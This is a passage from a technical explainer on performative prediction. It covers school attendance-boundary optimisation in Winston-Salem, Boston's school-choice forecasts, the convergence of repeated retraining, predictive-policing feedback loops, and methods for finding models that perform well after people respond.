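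They measured segregation with the dissimilarity index:

d = ½ Σ |g_s/G − h_s/H|

Here g_s is the number of pupils at school s who live in areas of lower socioeconomic status (SES), h_s is the number of other pupils there, and G and H are the district totals. The sum runs over all schools. If every school has the same mix, d is 0, and if no school has pupils from both groups, d is 1. In a district with two schools, d is 0.5 if one school takes 80% of the lower-SES pupils and 30% of the others.

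The data covered 22,302 pupils at 41 schools in 2022–23, with records from the three previous years. The choice model predicted which school each child attended from features such as race, neighbourhood, travel time, siblings, past opting out, the child's zoned school and that school's ratings relative to others. The researchers trained it on nine tenths of the pupils, tested it on the other tenth, and repeated this ten times. Their best model, which combines many small decision trees, predicted the right school for 74% of pupils. Always predicting the zoned school was right for 65%. The pupil's actual school was among the model's top three predictions 87% of the time.

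The optimisation worked as follows:

1. For each pupil, and for each school that might become that pupil's zoned school, the choice model gave a probability of attending each of the 41 schools.
2. The program drew one school at random from each set of probabilities. The result was a scenario, which states where every pupil would go under any map. The program generated 30 scenarios.
3. A solver assigned 6,373 census blocks to schools so as to minimise the average of d over the 30 scenarios. No school's enrolment could change by more than 15%, no drive to the zoned school could become more than 50% longer, and the zones had to stay connected.

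The solver stopped after 12 hours without proving that it had found the best map. The researchers also ran it with two simpler assumptions. In one, every pupil attends the zoned school. In the other, pupils opt out at fixed rates that match the district's overall pattern.

| Map | Dissimilarity | Pupils rezoned | Pupils opting out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.596 | – | 7,731 (35%) |
| Choice ignored | 0.403 | 5,369 (24%) | – |
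| Fixed opt-out rates | 0.462 | 4,397 (20%) | 7,433 (33%) |
| Trained choice model | 0.459 | 7,864 (35%) | 9,227 (41%) |

(For the map that ignores choice, the paper lists 5,731 pupils opting out, without explaining how anyone opts out when the model assumes that nobody does.)

Segregation falls by 32% when the map is drawn and scored as if everyone complied, and by 23% when the trained choice model is used for both steps. All these figures are model outputs, and nobody adopted any of the maps. The gap between 32% and 23% doesn't show how much a district would lose by ignoring choice. Measuring that loss would require scoring the first map with the trained choice model, and the paper doesn't report that score.

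The trained model's advantage over fixed opt-out rates is also small. When the researchers repeated the optimisation 100 times, the average score was 0.466, slightly worse than the 0.462 that fixed rates gave in the reported run. More scenarios should in principle make the choice of map more reliable, but with 50 the average rose to 0.495. In 61 of the 100 runs the score was still below 0.47, but many of the rest ended much closer to the current level of segregation. Guan and colleagues attribute this to the larger problem being harder to solve. Even a perfect solver would not remove the error in the choice model, because every scenario comes from that model.

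The 74% accuracy measures how well the model predicts choices under the existing boundaries, but the optimiser needs predictions for children whose zoned school has just changed. The boundaries had barely moved in decades, so the records contain almost no such children. The model has to infer their behaviour from children who already live in the other zone, some of whose families moved there for its school.

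Guan and colleagues acknowledge that their study "does not simulate a true 'game'" between boundaries and families. Their model updates a child's zoned school, but families do not react to the pupils whom the new map would bring to that school. They note that research on neighbourhood tipping suggests families may react, and that modelling this would require more demanding optimisation. The trained-model map rezones 38% of lower-SES pupils, so it would change the conditions that the predictor holds fixed. The study also treats families as choosing independently and covers only moves between schools in the district. Guan and colleagues cite earlier studies of white and affluent families who left after reassignment, and point out that families may leave for private or charter schools, but they had too little data to model this.

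Guan and colleagues suggest that the trained model led to so much more rezoning because larger changes are needed to offset the segregation that choice would bring back, but they leave a fuller explanation to future work. The optimiser's curse could produce the same pattern, since a search tends to find drastic maps whose results the model predicts too favourably. Only an independent check of the chosen map, ideally against what families do after a real boundary change, could distinguish between the two explanations.

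### What the district did next

Winston-Salem is now making a real boundary change, though a much smaller one. *A community-driven optimization framework for redrawing school attendance boundaries* (Guan, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes how the district and the researchers planned it together. They redrew 67 elementary, middle and high school zones at once, weighing travel distance, socioeconomic mix, compactness, and feeder patterns, which determine whether classmates move up to the next school together. A survey answered by more than 8,400 people set the weights on distance, mix and feeder patterns.

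The district knowingly adopted the crudest of the fixed predictors, modelling the school each child would be assigned to, whether or not the child would attend it. It judged choice too complex to forecast at that stage and preferred to reset the default assignments first. It left estimates of who would comply to later planning, before any new boundaries took effect. At the elementary level, the maps that balanced all four goals lowered dissimilarity between zones from 0.62 to 0.57 and rezoned about 16% of pupils. A map drawn for socioeconomic mix alone reached 0.54. These figures use a broader definition of lower SES than the earlier study and count assigned pupils only, so they aren't comparable with that study's 0.459.

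In June 2025 Frank Pantano, the project co-lead, said the district was "scaling back the scope of the changes" after hearing from residents (Clemmons Courier, *WS/FCS hosting second round of feedback sessions for redistricting*, 2025). The revised maps rezoned 11.7% of pupil addresses. According to Winston-Salem/Forsyth County Schools' *Board of Education Wrap-Up*, they would shorten the average bus route by 1.19 miles, cut the number of split feeder patterns by 31% and improve socioeconomic diversity by 5.1%. The notice doesn't explain how the district measured diversity, so the last figure can't be compared with the 23% in the earlier study.

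The school board approved the new boundaries in May 2026, for use from the 2027–28 school year. WHQR's *WS/FCS approves new residential boundaries for 2027-28 school year* (2026) reports that some members doubted whether the district could manage such a change while recovering from a financial crisis. Under the timetable in *WS/FCS boundary notices bring school and transportation decisions for families* (Montgomery, 2026), affected families were to receive notices by 1 October 2026. They then had until 1 November to keep a child at the current school, if they could provide transport themselves.

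Those decisions are the first direct evidence of how families respond to the new map, but they will be hard to interpret. Families with a car and flexible mornings can stay more easily than others, so the pupils who move may come disproportionately from poorer homes. Because current pupils can stay, each school's mix of pupils will change gradually as new children enter. If families react to the mix, much of their reaction will come years after the first enrolment count in 2027. The board has asked for a policy of reviewing boundaries every five years, which would at least let the district compare its maps with what followed.

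### Boston's forecasts and the outcome

Boston offers a rare test of school-choice forecasts against a real policy change. Since 1988 the city had used three zones for elementary admissions, and families could rank any school in their zone, any school within a mile and a few citywide schools. In 2013 the city compared several replacements, using forecasts that the economists Parag Pathak and Peng Shi made at the request of the mayor and the district. It chose a "Home-Based" plan, which gives each address its own list of nearby schools, with a guaranteed number from the higher quality tiers. For a typical applicant to K1, the grade before compulsory kindergarten, the plan added three schools to the list of options, removed sixteen and kept nine.

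*Demand Modeling, Forecasting, and Counterfactuals, Part I* (Pathak and Shi, 2014) set out updated forecasts and a plan for analysing them in January 2014, before families had finished submitting choices under the new rules, so Pathak and Shi could not adjust their methods afterwards to fit the results. *How Well Do Structural Demand Models Work?* (Pathak and Shi, 2017) then compared the forecasts with what happened.

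Their main model was a multinomial logit, a standard model of how people choose from a list. It gives each school j a score v_j for each child. The score depends on distance, siblings, test results, the school's racial mix and a general measure of the school's appeal. The probability that the child's family ranks school j first is

P(j) = e^(v_j) / Σ e^(v_m)

where the sum runs over all the schools on the family's list. If three schools have scores of 1, 0 and 0, their probabilities are 58%, 21% and 21%. If a new plan removes the third school, the scores stay the same and the probabilities become 73% and 27%. This is how the model predicts choices from a list that no family has yet seen, and it works only if tastes stay the same when the list changes. Pathak and Shi also tried a mixed logit, which lets tastes vary more between families, and it performed almost identically.

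For comparison they used a rule of thumb. It assumes that families put a child's current school first, then a sibling's school, then schools in a better tier, and then closer schools. (Children still learning English also put programmes designed for them ahead of tier and distance.)

The forecasts covered access to top-tier schools, the average distance to the assigned school, and the number of children left without a place after the first round in each of 14 neighbourhoods. Access is the chance that an average child would get a place at a top-tier school if the family ranked all such schools first. The table gives the error across neighbourhoods for K1 and for K2, the main kindergarten year. The last two columns show what the error would have been if Pathak and Shi had known exactly who would apply.

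| Result and grade | Logit | Rule of thumb | Logit, actual applicants | Rule of thumb, actual applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access, K1 (points) | 13 | 26 | 5 | 22 |
| Access, K2 (points) | 15 | 13 | 12 | 22 |
| Distance, K1 (miles) | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Distance, K2 (miles) | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Unassigned, K1 (children) | 22 | 30 | 7 | 8 |
| Unassigned, K2 (children) | 41 | 34 | 14 | 15 |

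The logit clearly beat the rule of thumb in K1, but in K2 it did slightly worse on access and on unassigned children. Its 95% prediction intervals for the number of unassigned K2 children should have contained the true number in about 13 of the 14 neighbourhoods, but did so in only two. Some of this overconfidence existed before the reform. In a test that used 2012 data to predict 2013, when the rules hadn't changed, the logit's intervals contained the outcome only about 70% of the time.

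Tastes were not the main problem. The logit's predicted first choice was wrong for 54% of K1 applicants and 32% of K2 applicants, and refitting the model to the choices families made under the new plan only lowered those rates to 49% and 31%. The city had also introduced a website displaying each school's tier, but it barely changed how often families ranked a top-tier school first. The rule of thumb had predicted that more than half would, and fewer than 35% did.

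(Guan and colleagues cite the Boston work as showing that logit models pick the right first choice less than half the time, and they call their own 74% a large improvement. The comparison is generous to them, since the Boston model was right for 68% of K2 applicants, and in Winston-Salem anyone could reach 65% by naming the zoned school.)

Most of the error came from predicting who would apply. Pathak and Shi had projected the number of applicants from past trends. More K2 children than expected were continuing from K1, because Pathak and Shi had misunderstood how the district reassigns such children between programmes. Fewer children who qualified as English learners applied, because another office had changed the language test. Fewer new children applied in both grades, although numbers had been rising. In some forecasts, these errors outweighed all others. When Pathak and Shi kept the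 predicted number of applicants from each neighbourhood but replaced the model's choices with the real ones, the error for unassigned K1 children was still 22, no lower than with the model's choices.

The rule of thumb did well in K2 only because its mistakes about tastes offset the mistakes about applicants. When Pathak and Shi replaced the forecast applicants with the actual ones, its error on K2 access rose from 13 points to 22. A district that chose between models by comparing their final forecasts with outcomes would therefore have chosen the worse model.

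Pathak and Shi conclude that choice models can predict the effects of a new plan if the other inputs are accurate. They treat the number of applicants as one of those inputs, but a new plan may affect who applies. They could not tell from their data whether the shortfall of new applicants reflected fewer young children in Boston or more families choosing charter schools, private schools or neighbouring districts. If some families left because of the new plan, part of the apparent demographic error was a response that the model left out.

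Forecast errors may not matter if they are the same for every plan, so Pathak and Shi also asked whether better information would have changed the ranking of the eight plans they compared. Boston tried only one of the new plans, so their benchmark was a logit refitted to the 2014 choices and applied to the 2014 applicants. Across all neighbourhoods and outcomes, the logit fitted to old data put 16% of pairs of plans in the wrong order, which fell to 5% when it was given the actual 2014 applicants. The rule of thumb got 32% wrong, compared with 50% for random guessing. Pathak and Shi accept that Boston might have picked a different plan with a better forecast of applicants, but they still prefer the logit to the alternative.

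The Allston-Brighton neighbourhood looks very much like a case of the optimiser's curse. The old-data forecast put K1 access there at 96.3% under the Home-Based plan, while the benchmark puts it at 77.5%. The forecast was too high for every plan, but for most of the others by 12 points or less. Only a close variant of the Home-Based plan had an error near its almost 19 points. The Home-Based plan fell from near the top of the ranking to second from the bottom, ahead of only the old three-zone system. Pathak and Shi picked this neighbourhood as an illustration, and Boston weighed many other factors, so the example doesn't show that the curse decided the outcome.

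Boston was also a favourable place to test a fixed predictor. Its deferred acceptance system gave families little reason to misreport their rankings, and the reform mostly changed which schools they could list. Families ranking schools in early 2014 still saw pupils assigned under the old plan and those pupils' test scores. Stable tastes in that first year are therefore weak evidence of how later families would respond once the new plan had changed who attended each school.

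## Retraining on data the model has changed

When a model stops fitting, the usual remedy is to retrain it on newer data. A district that forecasts enrolment does this every year. When the autumn figures arrive, staff refit the model and use it to plan the next round of boundaries, staffing and letters to families. But if the old model influenced the autumn figures, the new one is trained partly on the old one's effects, and deploying it changes the figures again.

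Perdomo and colleagues call an idealised version of this routine repeated risk minimisation. Write G(θ) for the model that best fits D(θ), the population that model θ produces. Each round replaces the current model with the best fit to the data it produced:

θ_{t+1} = G(θ_t)

The routine is idealised because each refit uses the whole population instead of a sample, and families finish responding to one model before the district fits the next. A performatively stable model is one that G leaves unchanged, but retraining does not always reach such a model.

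### A forecast republished every year

Suppose a district publishes a forecast each winter of how many families will apply to a popular school. Its model is a single number. With squared loss, the number that best fits last year's data is last year's number of applicants, so retraining just means publishing that number. Some families stay away when they expect heavy competition for places. At one school,

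applicants = 432 − 0.8 × forecast

and at another, where families react more strongly,

applicants = 528 − 1.2 × forecast

The district starts with a forecast of 200 for each school.

| Year | Forecast, milder response | Forecast, stronger response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 272 | 288 |
| 3 | 214 | 182 |
| 4 | 260 | 309 |
| 5 | 224 | 157 |
| 6 | 253 | 340 |

At both schools, a forecast of 240 applicants would come true. With the milder response, retraining moves the forecast toward 240. Each forecast is on the opposite side of 240 from the previous one and 0.8 times as far away, so it takes ten refits to come within 5 applicants and 17 to come within 1. With the stronger response, each forecast is 1.2 times as far from 240 as the previous one, and by the tenth refit the formula gives a negative number of applicants. In practice, nobody would apply that year, so the district would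 forecast zero for the next. Then 528 families would apply, and the forecast would alternate between 0 and 528 from then on.

The district makes no statistical mistake at either school, since every forecast describes the previous year exactly. A planner who forecast 288 and got 182 might conclude that the neighbourhood was volatile, when the forecast had caused the swing.

### The convergence theorem

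Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining works under three conditions:

- The loss is strongly convex, with constant γ. For any single case, the loss curves upward at least as steeply as a parabola with curvature γ as the parameters change. The best fit is then the bottom of a bowl and not somewhere on a flat floor.
- The loss is smooth, with constant β. The gradient, which is the slope of the loss as the parameters change, differs by at most β between two cases that are one unit apart. A small change in the data can therefore move the best fit only a little.
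- The distribution map is ε-sensitive, so a small change in the model moves the population only a little.

If ε is less than γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining converges to it from any starting point:

‖θ_t − θ_PS‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)^t ‖θ_0 − θ_PS‖

For the school forecast with loss ½(z − θ)², both γ and β equal 1, so the threshold sensitivity is 1. The two schools, with sensitivities of 0.8 and 1.2, are below and above it respectively. At the 500-place school described earlier, where every four extra pupils in the forecast deterred one pupil, an initial error of 40 pupils would fall below 1 after three refits.

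The proof compares what happens after deploying two different models, θ and φ.

1. Retraining after φ gives G(φ). The average gradient at G(φ) on the population D(φ) is zero, because G(φ) is the best fit there. (This assumes that the best fit is not at the edge of the allowed range. The full proof covers that case too.)
2. Keep the model at G(φ) but swap the population for D(θ). Sensitivity limits the distance between the two populations to ε‖θ − φ‖, and smoothness limits the change in gradient to β per unit of that distance. The average gradient is now at most εβ‖θ − φ‖.
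3. By strong convexity, the gradient grows by at least γ for each unit of distance from the best fit. G(φ) must therefore lie within (εβ/γ)‖θ − φ‖ of G(θ), which is the best fit to D(θ).
4. If εβ/γ is below 1, retraining brings any two models closer together by at least that factor. Successive refits change the model less and less, so it settles at a point that retraining leaves unchanged. There can't be two such points, because retraining would have to leave both where they are and also bring them closer together.

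Step 4 is the Banach fixed-point theorem. Unlike the 1954 argument, it also supplies a way to reach the fixed point.

### What goes wrong without each condition

Retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is missing. Perdomo and colleagues give an example without strong convexity, in which a parameter θ lies between −1 and 1, the outcome is y = εθ and the loss is βyθ. For a fixed y, this loss is a straight line in θ, so the best fit is at one end of the range. If θ is positive, the outcome is positive and the best fit is −1. The outcome then becomes negative and the best fit is 1. The model alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is, and never reaches the stable value of 0.

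Without smoothness, retraining can cycle even when families barely react to the forecast. Suppose the district records only whether a year was quiet (fewer than 240 applicants) or busy, and forecasts 180 applicants after a quiet year and 300 after a busy one. Families respond according to a simple rule: applicants = 264 − 0.1 × forecast. A forecast of 300 brings 234 applicants, a quiet year. The next forecast is 180, which brings 246 applicants, a busy year, and the cycle repeats. The sensitivity is only 0.1, but a small change that moves the count across 240 changes the next forecast by 120.

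At the school with the stronger response, sensitivity is too high for repeated retraining to settle on a stable forecast. Retraining can fail even when sensitivity is exactly at the threshold. For example, if applicants = 480 − forecast, a first forecast of 200 is followed by forecasts of 280, 200, 280 and so on without end.

Common losses often fail the first condition. Farina and Perdomo point out that neither squared loss nor log loss is strongly convex for every case once a model has several features. The standard fix is regularisation, which adds a penalty for large parameters and so increases γ. It can force convergence, but possibly to a bad model. At the school with the stronger response, adding a penalty of ¼θ² to the loss makes each new forecast two thirds of last year's count. The forecasts now converge to 196, which is stable under the penalised loss but almost 100 below the 293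 families who apply each year.

### Smaller steps and longer memories

A planner can also update the model more cautiously. Gradient descent moves the parameters towards a better fit without jumping to the best one. For the single-number forecast, this moves the forecast part of the way to the latest count. The planner can also refit the model to every past year, not just the latest. The table shows both methods for the school with the stronger response.

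| Refits | Last year's count | Halfway to last year's count | Average of all past counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 1 | 288 | 244 | 288 |
| 2 | 182 | 240 | 235 |
| 3 | 309 | 240 | 239 |
| 4 | 157 | 240 | 239 |

Both methods stop the oscillation, but neither helps when a forecast is strongly self-fulfilling. Suppose popularity attracts families, so that applicants = 1.2 × forecast − 48. The stable forecast is again 240, but a forecast of 200 brings 192 applicants. Moving halfway gives a forecast of 196, which is further from 240, and smaller steps only slow the drift. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020) prove in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* that γ/β is a sharp threshold for gradient descent too. A suitable step size always leads to the stable model when the data's sensitivity to the model is below γ/β, but at or above that threshold there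 are problems on which every step size fails.

*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) gives more general support for keeping old data. It proves that retraining on earlier rounds as well as the latest can converge faster, and on a broader class of problems, than retraining on the latest round alone. If the loss is strongly convex, refitting to all past rounds and then choosing at random among the resulting models is also one way to obtain the stable mixtures of Farina and Perdomo. The drawback for a district is that old data also contain changes unrelated to the forecast. If a new housing estate adds 50 applicants a year, a ten-year average will be slow to reflect it.

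Families who ignore the forecast make retraining more stable. Lee and Zrnic prove that if a share α of the data comes from people who don't respond to the model, the contraction factor is multiplied by 1 − α. If a quarter of the data came from such families, the factor of 1.2 under the stronger response would fall to 0.9, and plain yearly retraining would converge.

Real counts also contain errors, and feedback carries them into later years. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (2026), which studies several forecasters who influence one another's data, gives a bound that also applies to one. If each refit is off by at most η and the contraction factor is c, the model eventually stays within about η/(1 − c) of the stable point. At the school with the milder response, c is 0.8, so an error of up to 10 applicants a year could at worst keep the forecast 50 away from 240, if the errors alternate in sign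 and reinforce the swings. If the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 10, the forecast's standard deviation around 240 is about 17.

### How often to deploy

So far each refit has used the whole population. With only a sample, the planner has to decide how much data to collect before releasing a new model. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compare two schedules for releasing models trained by gradient steps. Greedy deployment releases a new model after every observation. Lazy deployment gathers many observations under one model before releasing the update.

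Below the threshold, both schedules converge. Let δ be the target for the expected squared distance from the stable model. Greedy deployment needs equal numbers of observations and deployments, proportional to 1/δ. For lazy deployment, suppose the number of observations collected after the kth deployment grows as k^α. Lazy deployment then needs about 1/δ^(1/α) deployments and 1/δ^((α+1)/α) observations. With α = 2, getting ten times closer to the stable model takes ten times as many deployments and a thousand times as many observations under lazy deployment, and a hundred times as many of each under greedy deployment.

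In simulations, greedy deployment did better when feedback was weak, and lazy deployment did better when it was strong. In one simulation, based on records of 18,357 loan applicants, the applicants adjusted their finances to lower their predicted risk of default. The theorem guaranteed convergence only for sensitivities up to about 0.01, but full retraining still converged at a sensitivity of 100. The threshold γ/β covers the worst case, so retraining may still work in a district that exceeds it.

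A district that deploys once a year can't realistically use the greedy option, because a whole year's applications arrive under one forecast. It usually has plenty of data per deployment but very few deployments. Even with perfect counts, the milder school's forecast would need 17 refits, and so 17 years, to come within one applicant of 240, and the neighbourhood would probably have changed by then. Hardt's method of estimating feedback from two consecutive refits would be much quicker if the response is linear. The milder school's forecasts of 200, 272 and 214.4 changed by 72 and then by −57.6, a ratio of −0.8, so the stable forecast is 200 + 72/(1 + 0.8) = 240. The same calculation also gives 240 for the school with the stronger response, where retraining alone never reaches it.

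Without such an assumption, a model with many parameters can need far more deployments. Farina and Perdomo (2026) prove in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* that about d·log(1/a) deployments are enough to find a stable mixture of models, where d is the number of parameters and a is the permitted error. When a is small, no method can do much better in the worst case. With ten parameters and an error of 0.01, the formula gives 46 deployments, ignoring constant factors. That could be manageable for an online platform that updates its model every week, but a school district that updates once a year would need nearly half a century.

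### Below, at and above the threshold

Retraining can fail above the threshold, but a better method might still find a stable model there. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides and colleagues, January 2026) establishes when this is possible. The threshold is ρ = 1, where ρ = εβ/γ.

When ρ is below 1, retraining converges, but the number of refits needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − ρ). A school forecast that starts 40 applicants away from the stable value comes within 1 applicant of it after 17 refits if ρ is 0.8, and after 368 if ρ is 0.99.

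When ρ = 1, plain retraining may cycle forever, but other algorithms find an approximately stable model efficiently. Some still work when ρ is slightly above 1, though it must be closer to 1 if the planner demands more accuracy. Farina and Perdomo's deployment-saving method also works at ρ = 1, using only samples. It finds a suitable mixture of models and averages their parameters to produce a stable model.

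When ρ is slightly higher, finding a stable model becomes PPAD-complete, which means it is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by changing strategy alone. Every finite game has at least one if players may randomise, but nobody knows a fast method that works for every game, and most researchers doubt that one exists. Anagnostides and colleagues show that each problem can be translated into the other, so a fast general method for either would also solve the other quickly. With a permitted error of 0.001, the hardness result already applies to problems with ρ of about 1.07.

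They also prove a limit that does not depend on assumptions about PPAD. Slightly above the threshold, a method that can learn about the population only by proposing a model and seeing its refit may need a number of refits that grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

These results describe the worst case, and an ordinary case can be much easier. In the school forecast with the stronger response, ρ is 1.2, but anyone who knows the formula can find the stable forecast by dividing 528 by 2.2. Finding a stable forecast is hard only when there are many parameters that affect one another. It can still be hard when the response is linear and the loss is quadratic, but only because the parameters must stay within fixed limits. Without limits, a linear response gives a set of simultaneous equations, which a computer solves easily.

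For a district with a large model and strong feedback, the results rule out a general guarantee that retraining or any other method will reach a single stable model in a reasonable time. Yearly retraining might still work, but the district would have to check whether the model changes less with each refit. Randomising among models avoids this computational difficulty but may reduce accuracy.

### Data that confirm the model

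Suppose retraining converges, and every year the district forecasts 240 applicants and 240 families apply. This record fits a school where a higher forecast deters families (applicants = 432 − 0.8 × forecast), a school where 240 families apply whatever the district publishes, and a school where a higher forecast brings extra teachers and so attracts families (applicants = 48 + 0.8 × forecast). If the district raised its forecast to 300, these schools would get 192, 240 and 288 applicants respectively. The district can't tell from this record how its forecast affects applications, because the forecast stopped varying once retraining converged.

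A model can also look right because it determines which facts anyone records. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe data feedback loops, in which a model's outputs enter the data that train later models, as when language models learn from text that earlier models wrote. Predictive policing is a well-studied example. The software forecasts where crime will occur, the police patrol there, and the crimes they discover go into the next forecast.

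Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, model this with an urn of balls in two colours, one for each of two areas. Each day the department draws a ball, sends its only officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour. In this model, patrols affect only the crime records, not the crime itself.

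If both areas have the same crime rate, the department never learns this. The long-run share of patrols depends on the starting balls and on chance. With one ball of each colour at the start, every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. If a visit discovers a crime 10% of the time in one area and 11% in the other, the share of patrols sent to the second area approaches 100%, although a proportionate share would be about 52%.

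The first area's share can take a very long time to shrink. In a rough calculation that ignores chance and starts with equal numbers of balls, it falls to a tenth only after the second area's balls have grown in number by a factor of about 30 billion. The shift is faster when crime rates differ more and when old records expire. Ensign and colleagues simulated both conditions using data on drug crime in Oakland, California, which Kristian Lum and William Isaac had assembled for an earlier study. The two areas with the most police records had 609 and 379 past incidents. Estimates of actual drug use implied 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, respectively, so the area with more records should have received 56.7% of patrols. Over 1,000 simulated days, its share approached 100%.

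Crimes that residents report weaken the loop because they enter the records regardless of where the police are. With reported and discovered crimes weighted equally, the urn formula without expiring records gives the first area a long-run share of about 60%. That is close to the correct 56.7%, but it depends on residents reporting crime at its true rate in both areas, an assumption Ensign and colleagues consider generous.

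Their correction is to discard some of the discovered crimes. If 90% of patrols go to one area, the department drops 90% of the crimes that officers discover there and 10% of those discovered in the other area. With this change, the simulated patrols approached the correct shares. The correction also helped in simulations of PredPol, a commercial system that police in Los Angeles and other cities had used. PredPol's forecasts had varied wildly between runs without settling at the true rates, but after the correction they fluctuated around those rates. All of this evidence comes from simulations, which show that the loop can arise but not how much it distorted policing in any city.

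A school district could create the same loop by holding information evenings about a new programme, recording interest only from families who attend, and using that record to choose next year's locations. It could use a similar correction if it chose locations partly at random and recorded each location's probability of being chosen. Reweighting cannot estimate interest in a neighbourhood that had no chance of an evening, because the district has no records from there. It also corrects only for how the district chose locations, so if the evenings persuade families to apply, the corrected figures still include that effect.

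## Finding what works best after people respond

Retraining leads at best to a stable model, but another model may have a lower performative risk. To find it, a district has to learn how families would respond to models it has never used. That can be slow and expensive, so it helps to know first how much lower the risk could be.

### When a stable model is good enough

Perdomo and colleagues show that the distance r between the stable and optimal models is at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how fast the loss function changes with the data. They derive this bound by comparing a loss with a gain.

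1. On the population that the stable model produces, the stable model fits best. Strong convexity makes the optimal model worse there by at least γr²/2.
2. Deploying the optimal model moves the population by at most εr, which can lower its risk by at most Lεr.
3. The optimal model's performative risk is no higher than the stable model's, so the gain must cover the loss. Lεr is therefore at least γr²/2, which means that r is at most 2Lε/γ.

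The same steps give a limit on how much accuracy a district gives up by choosing a stable model over the one that works best after people respond. The gain minus the loss, Lεr − γr²/2, is at most L²ε²/(2γ). (Perdomo and colleagues give a looser limit.) In the sibling example, where L = 1, ε = 0.2 and γ = 2, the limit is 0.01 and the actual difference in risk is 0.001. Because ε is squared, halving the feedback divides the limit by four. A district with weak feedback can therefore stop at a stable model.

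For a simple headcount, the stable forecast may already be optimal. This is the case when publishing a forecast shifts the average number of applicants but leaves the chance variation unchanged. The stable and optimal forecasts differ when the forecast affects the variation too. Suppose a school gets 240 applicants on average whatever the district forecasts, but the standard deviation is half the forecast. The stable forecast is 240, with a typical error of 120. The optimal forecast is 192, which is too low on average but has a typical error of 107.

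With strong feedback, the stable model can be the worst one available. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example that adapts easily to a school. A district chooses how strongly to back a new language programme, θ, from 0 (no backing) to 1 (full backing). Families' interest is z = 0.8θ. The loss is ½θ² − θz, the cost of the backing minus the benefit of backing something families want. If the district starts with full backing, interest is 0.8, so its next refit sets backing to 0.8. Interest then falls to 0.64, the next refit lowers backing to match, and both shrink towards zero. Yet the performative risk is −0.3θ², which is lowest at full backing and highest at zero.

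The sensitivity here is 0.8, below the retraining threshold of 1, so the convergence theorem applies, yet retraining moves steadily from the best choice to the worst. The distance bound doesn't rule this out, because it is 1.6 and the whole scale is only 1 unit long. If the district had used squared error, ½(z − θ)², every refit would have been the same but zero backing would have been the best choice, so the district couldn't distinguish the two cases by looking only at the refits.

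### Trying small changes

Trial and error assumes the least about the form of people's response. The district deploys a model, measures its risk, then deploys a slightly different one and measures again. It uses the difference to estimate the slope of the performative risk, and adjusts the next model in the direction that lowers the risk. This is called derivative-free optimisation because it estimates slopes from measured values without a formula for them.

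At the school where applicants = 528 − 1.2 × forecast, retraining makes the forecasts swing ever more widely. Suppose the district instead tries forecasts of 200, 210 and 220. The squared errors are 7,744, 4,356 and 1,936, and the parabola through these three points is lowest at 240, the correct forecast. Real counts also vary by chance, which makes this estimate less reliable. If the number of applicants has a standard deviation of 10, the difference between the first two squared errors averages 3,388, with a standard deviation of about 2,200.

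Going downhill reliably finds the best model only if the performative risk is convex, so that it has no separate valleys to get stuck in. Miller and colleagues prove that the risk is convex when ε is at most γ/(2β), half the threshold for retraining, and a condition called mixture dominance holds. This condition requires that when one model lies between two others, the population it produces is no harder for any fixed model to predict than a blend of the populations the other two produce. The sibling example meets this condition and has a threshold of 0.5. When ε is above 0.5, the risk curve bends downward and the best model is the most extreme one allowed.

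Some responses make the best model much easier to find. Miller and colleagues describe an election forecast in which a large predicted margin for either side discourages people from voting. If the forecast only adds a linear shift to the outcome, the performative risk under squared error is convex, however strong the feedback is. The school with the swinging forecasts responds this way, so three trials were enough.

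The general guarantee is weaker. These methods need roughly d²/Δ² observations to get within Δ of the lowest risk for a model with d parameters, and the model changes slightly after each observation. In Miller and colleagues' simulation of loan applicants, the search had not fully converged after a million observations. When they made the feedback very strong, they could not tune the search to reach useful accuracy.

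### Ruling out models without trying them

If the performative risk has several valleys, a planner has to search more widely. Bandit algorithms are designed for this. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines, or one-armed bandits, who has to spend money to learn which one pays best. The usual measure is regret, the total excess risk over T rounds of searching:

Reg(T) = Σ [PR(θ_t) − PR(θ_PO)]

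A gambler sees only the payout. A district sees the whole population that its model produced, and can calculate how any other model would have scored on it. Meena Jagadeesan and colleagues built a search method on this difference in 2022. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain, an untried model's performative risk can differ from its score on existing data only as far as the population could move:

|PR(θ′) − Risk(θ′, D(θ_t))| ≤ Lε‖θ′ − θ_t‖

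This gives each untried model a highest and a lowest possible risk. The district can rule out a model without deploying it if its lowest possible risk is above another model's highest.

In the sibling example, θ can run from −0.5 to 0.5. Suppose the district deploys the model fitted to its old data, θ = 0.1, and finds a risk of 0.236. With L = 1 and ε = 0.2, the data from this one deployment rule out every value below −0.06 and above 0.34, or 60% of the range. If the district had seen only the score of 0.236, it could have ruled out nothing, since any other model might have scored lower. The most promising value left is 0.22. Deploying it shrinks the remaining candidates from 40% of the range to about 31%, so progress slows quickly. (These figures ignore sampling error.)

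The method works even if the performative risk is not convex, but it requires an upper limit on the sensitivity. A district that wrongly assumed ε = 0.02 would have ruled out every value above about 0.16 after its first deployment, including the best one, 0.167.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret guarantee is

√T + T^((d+1)/(d+2)) × (Lε)^(d/(d+2))

where d is at most the number of parameters. Without feedback the second term vanishes, and the district faces only ordinary sampling error. With feedback, the second term eventually dominates, and the average excess risk per round shrinks like T^(−1/(d+2)). To halve it, a district needs 8 times as many rounds with one parameter and 4,096 times as many with ten.

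### Fitting the response first

Plug-in methods are faster because they assume a form for the response. The planner estimates the response from a few deployments, then computes the best model as if the estimate were true. Miller and colleagues give a three-step method for the case where each observation is a base value plus a shift proportional to the model's parameters, z = z₀ + Mθ.

1. Deploy n randomly chosen models, record an observation under each, and estimate M by ordinary regression.
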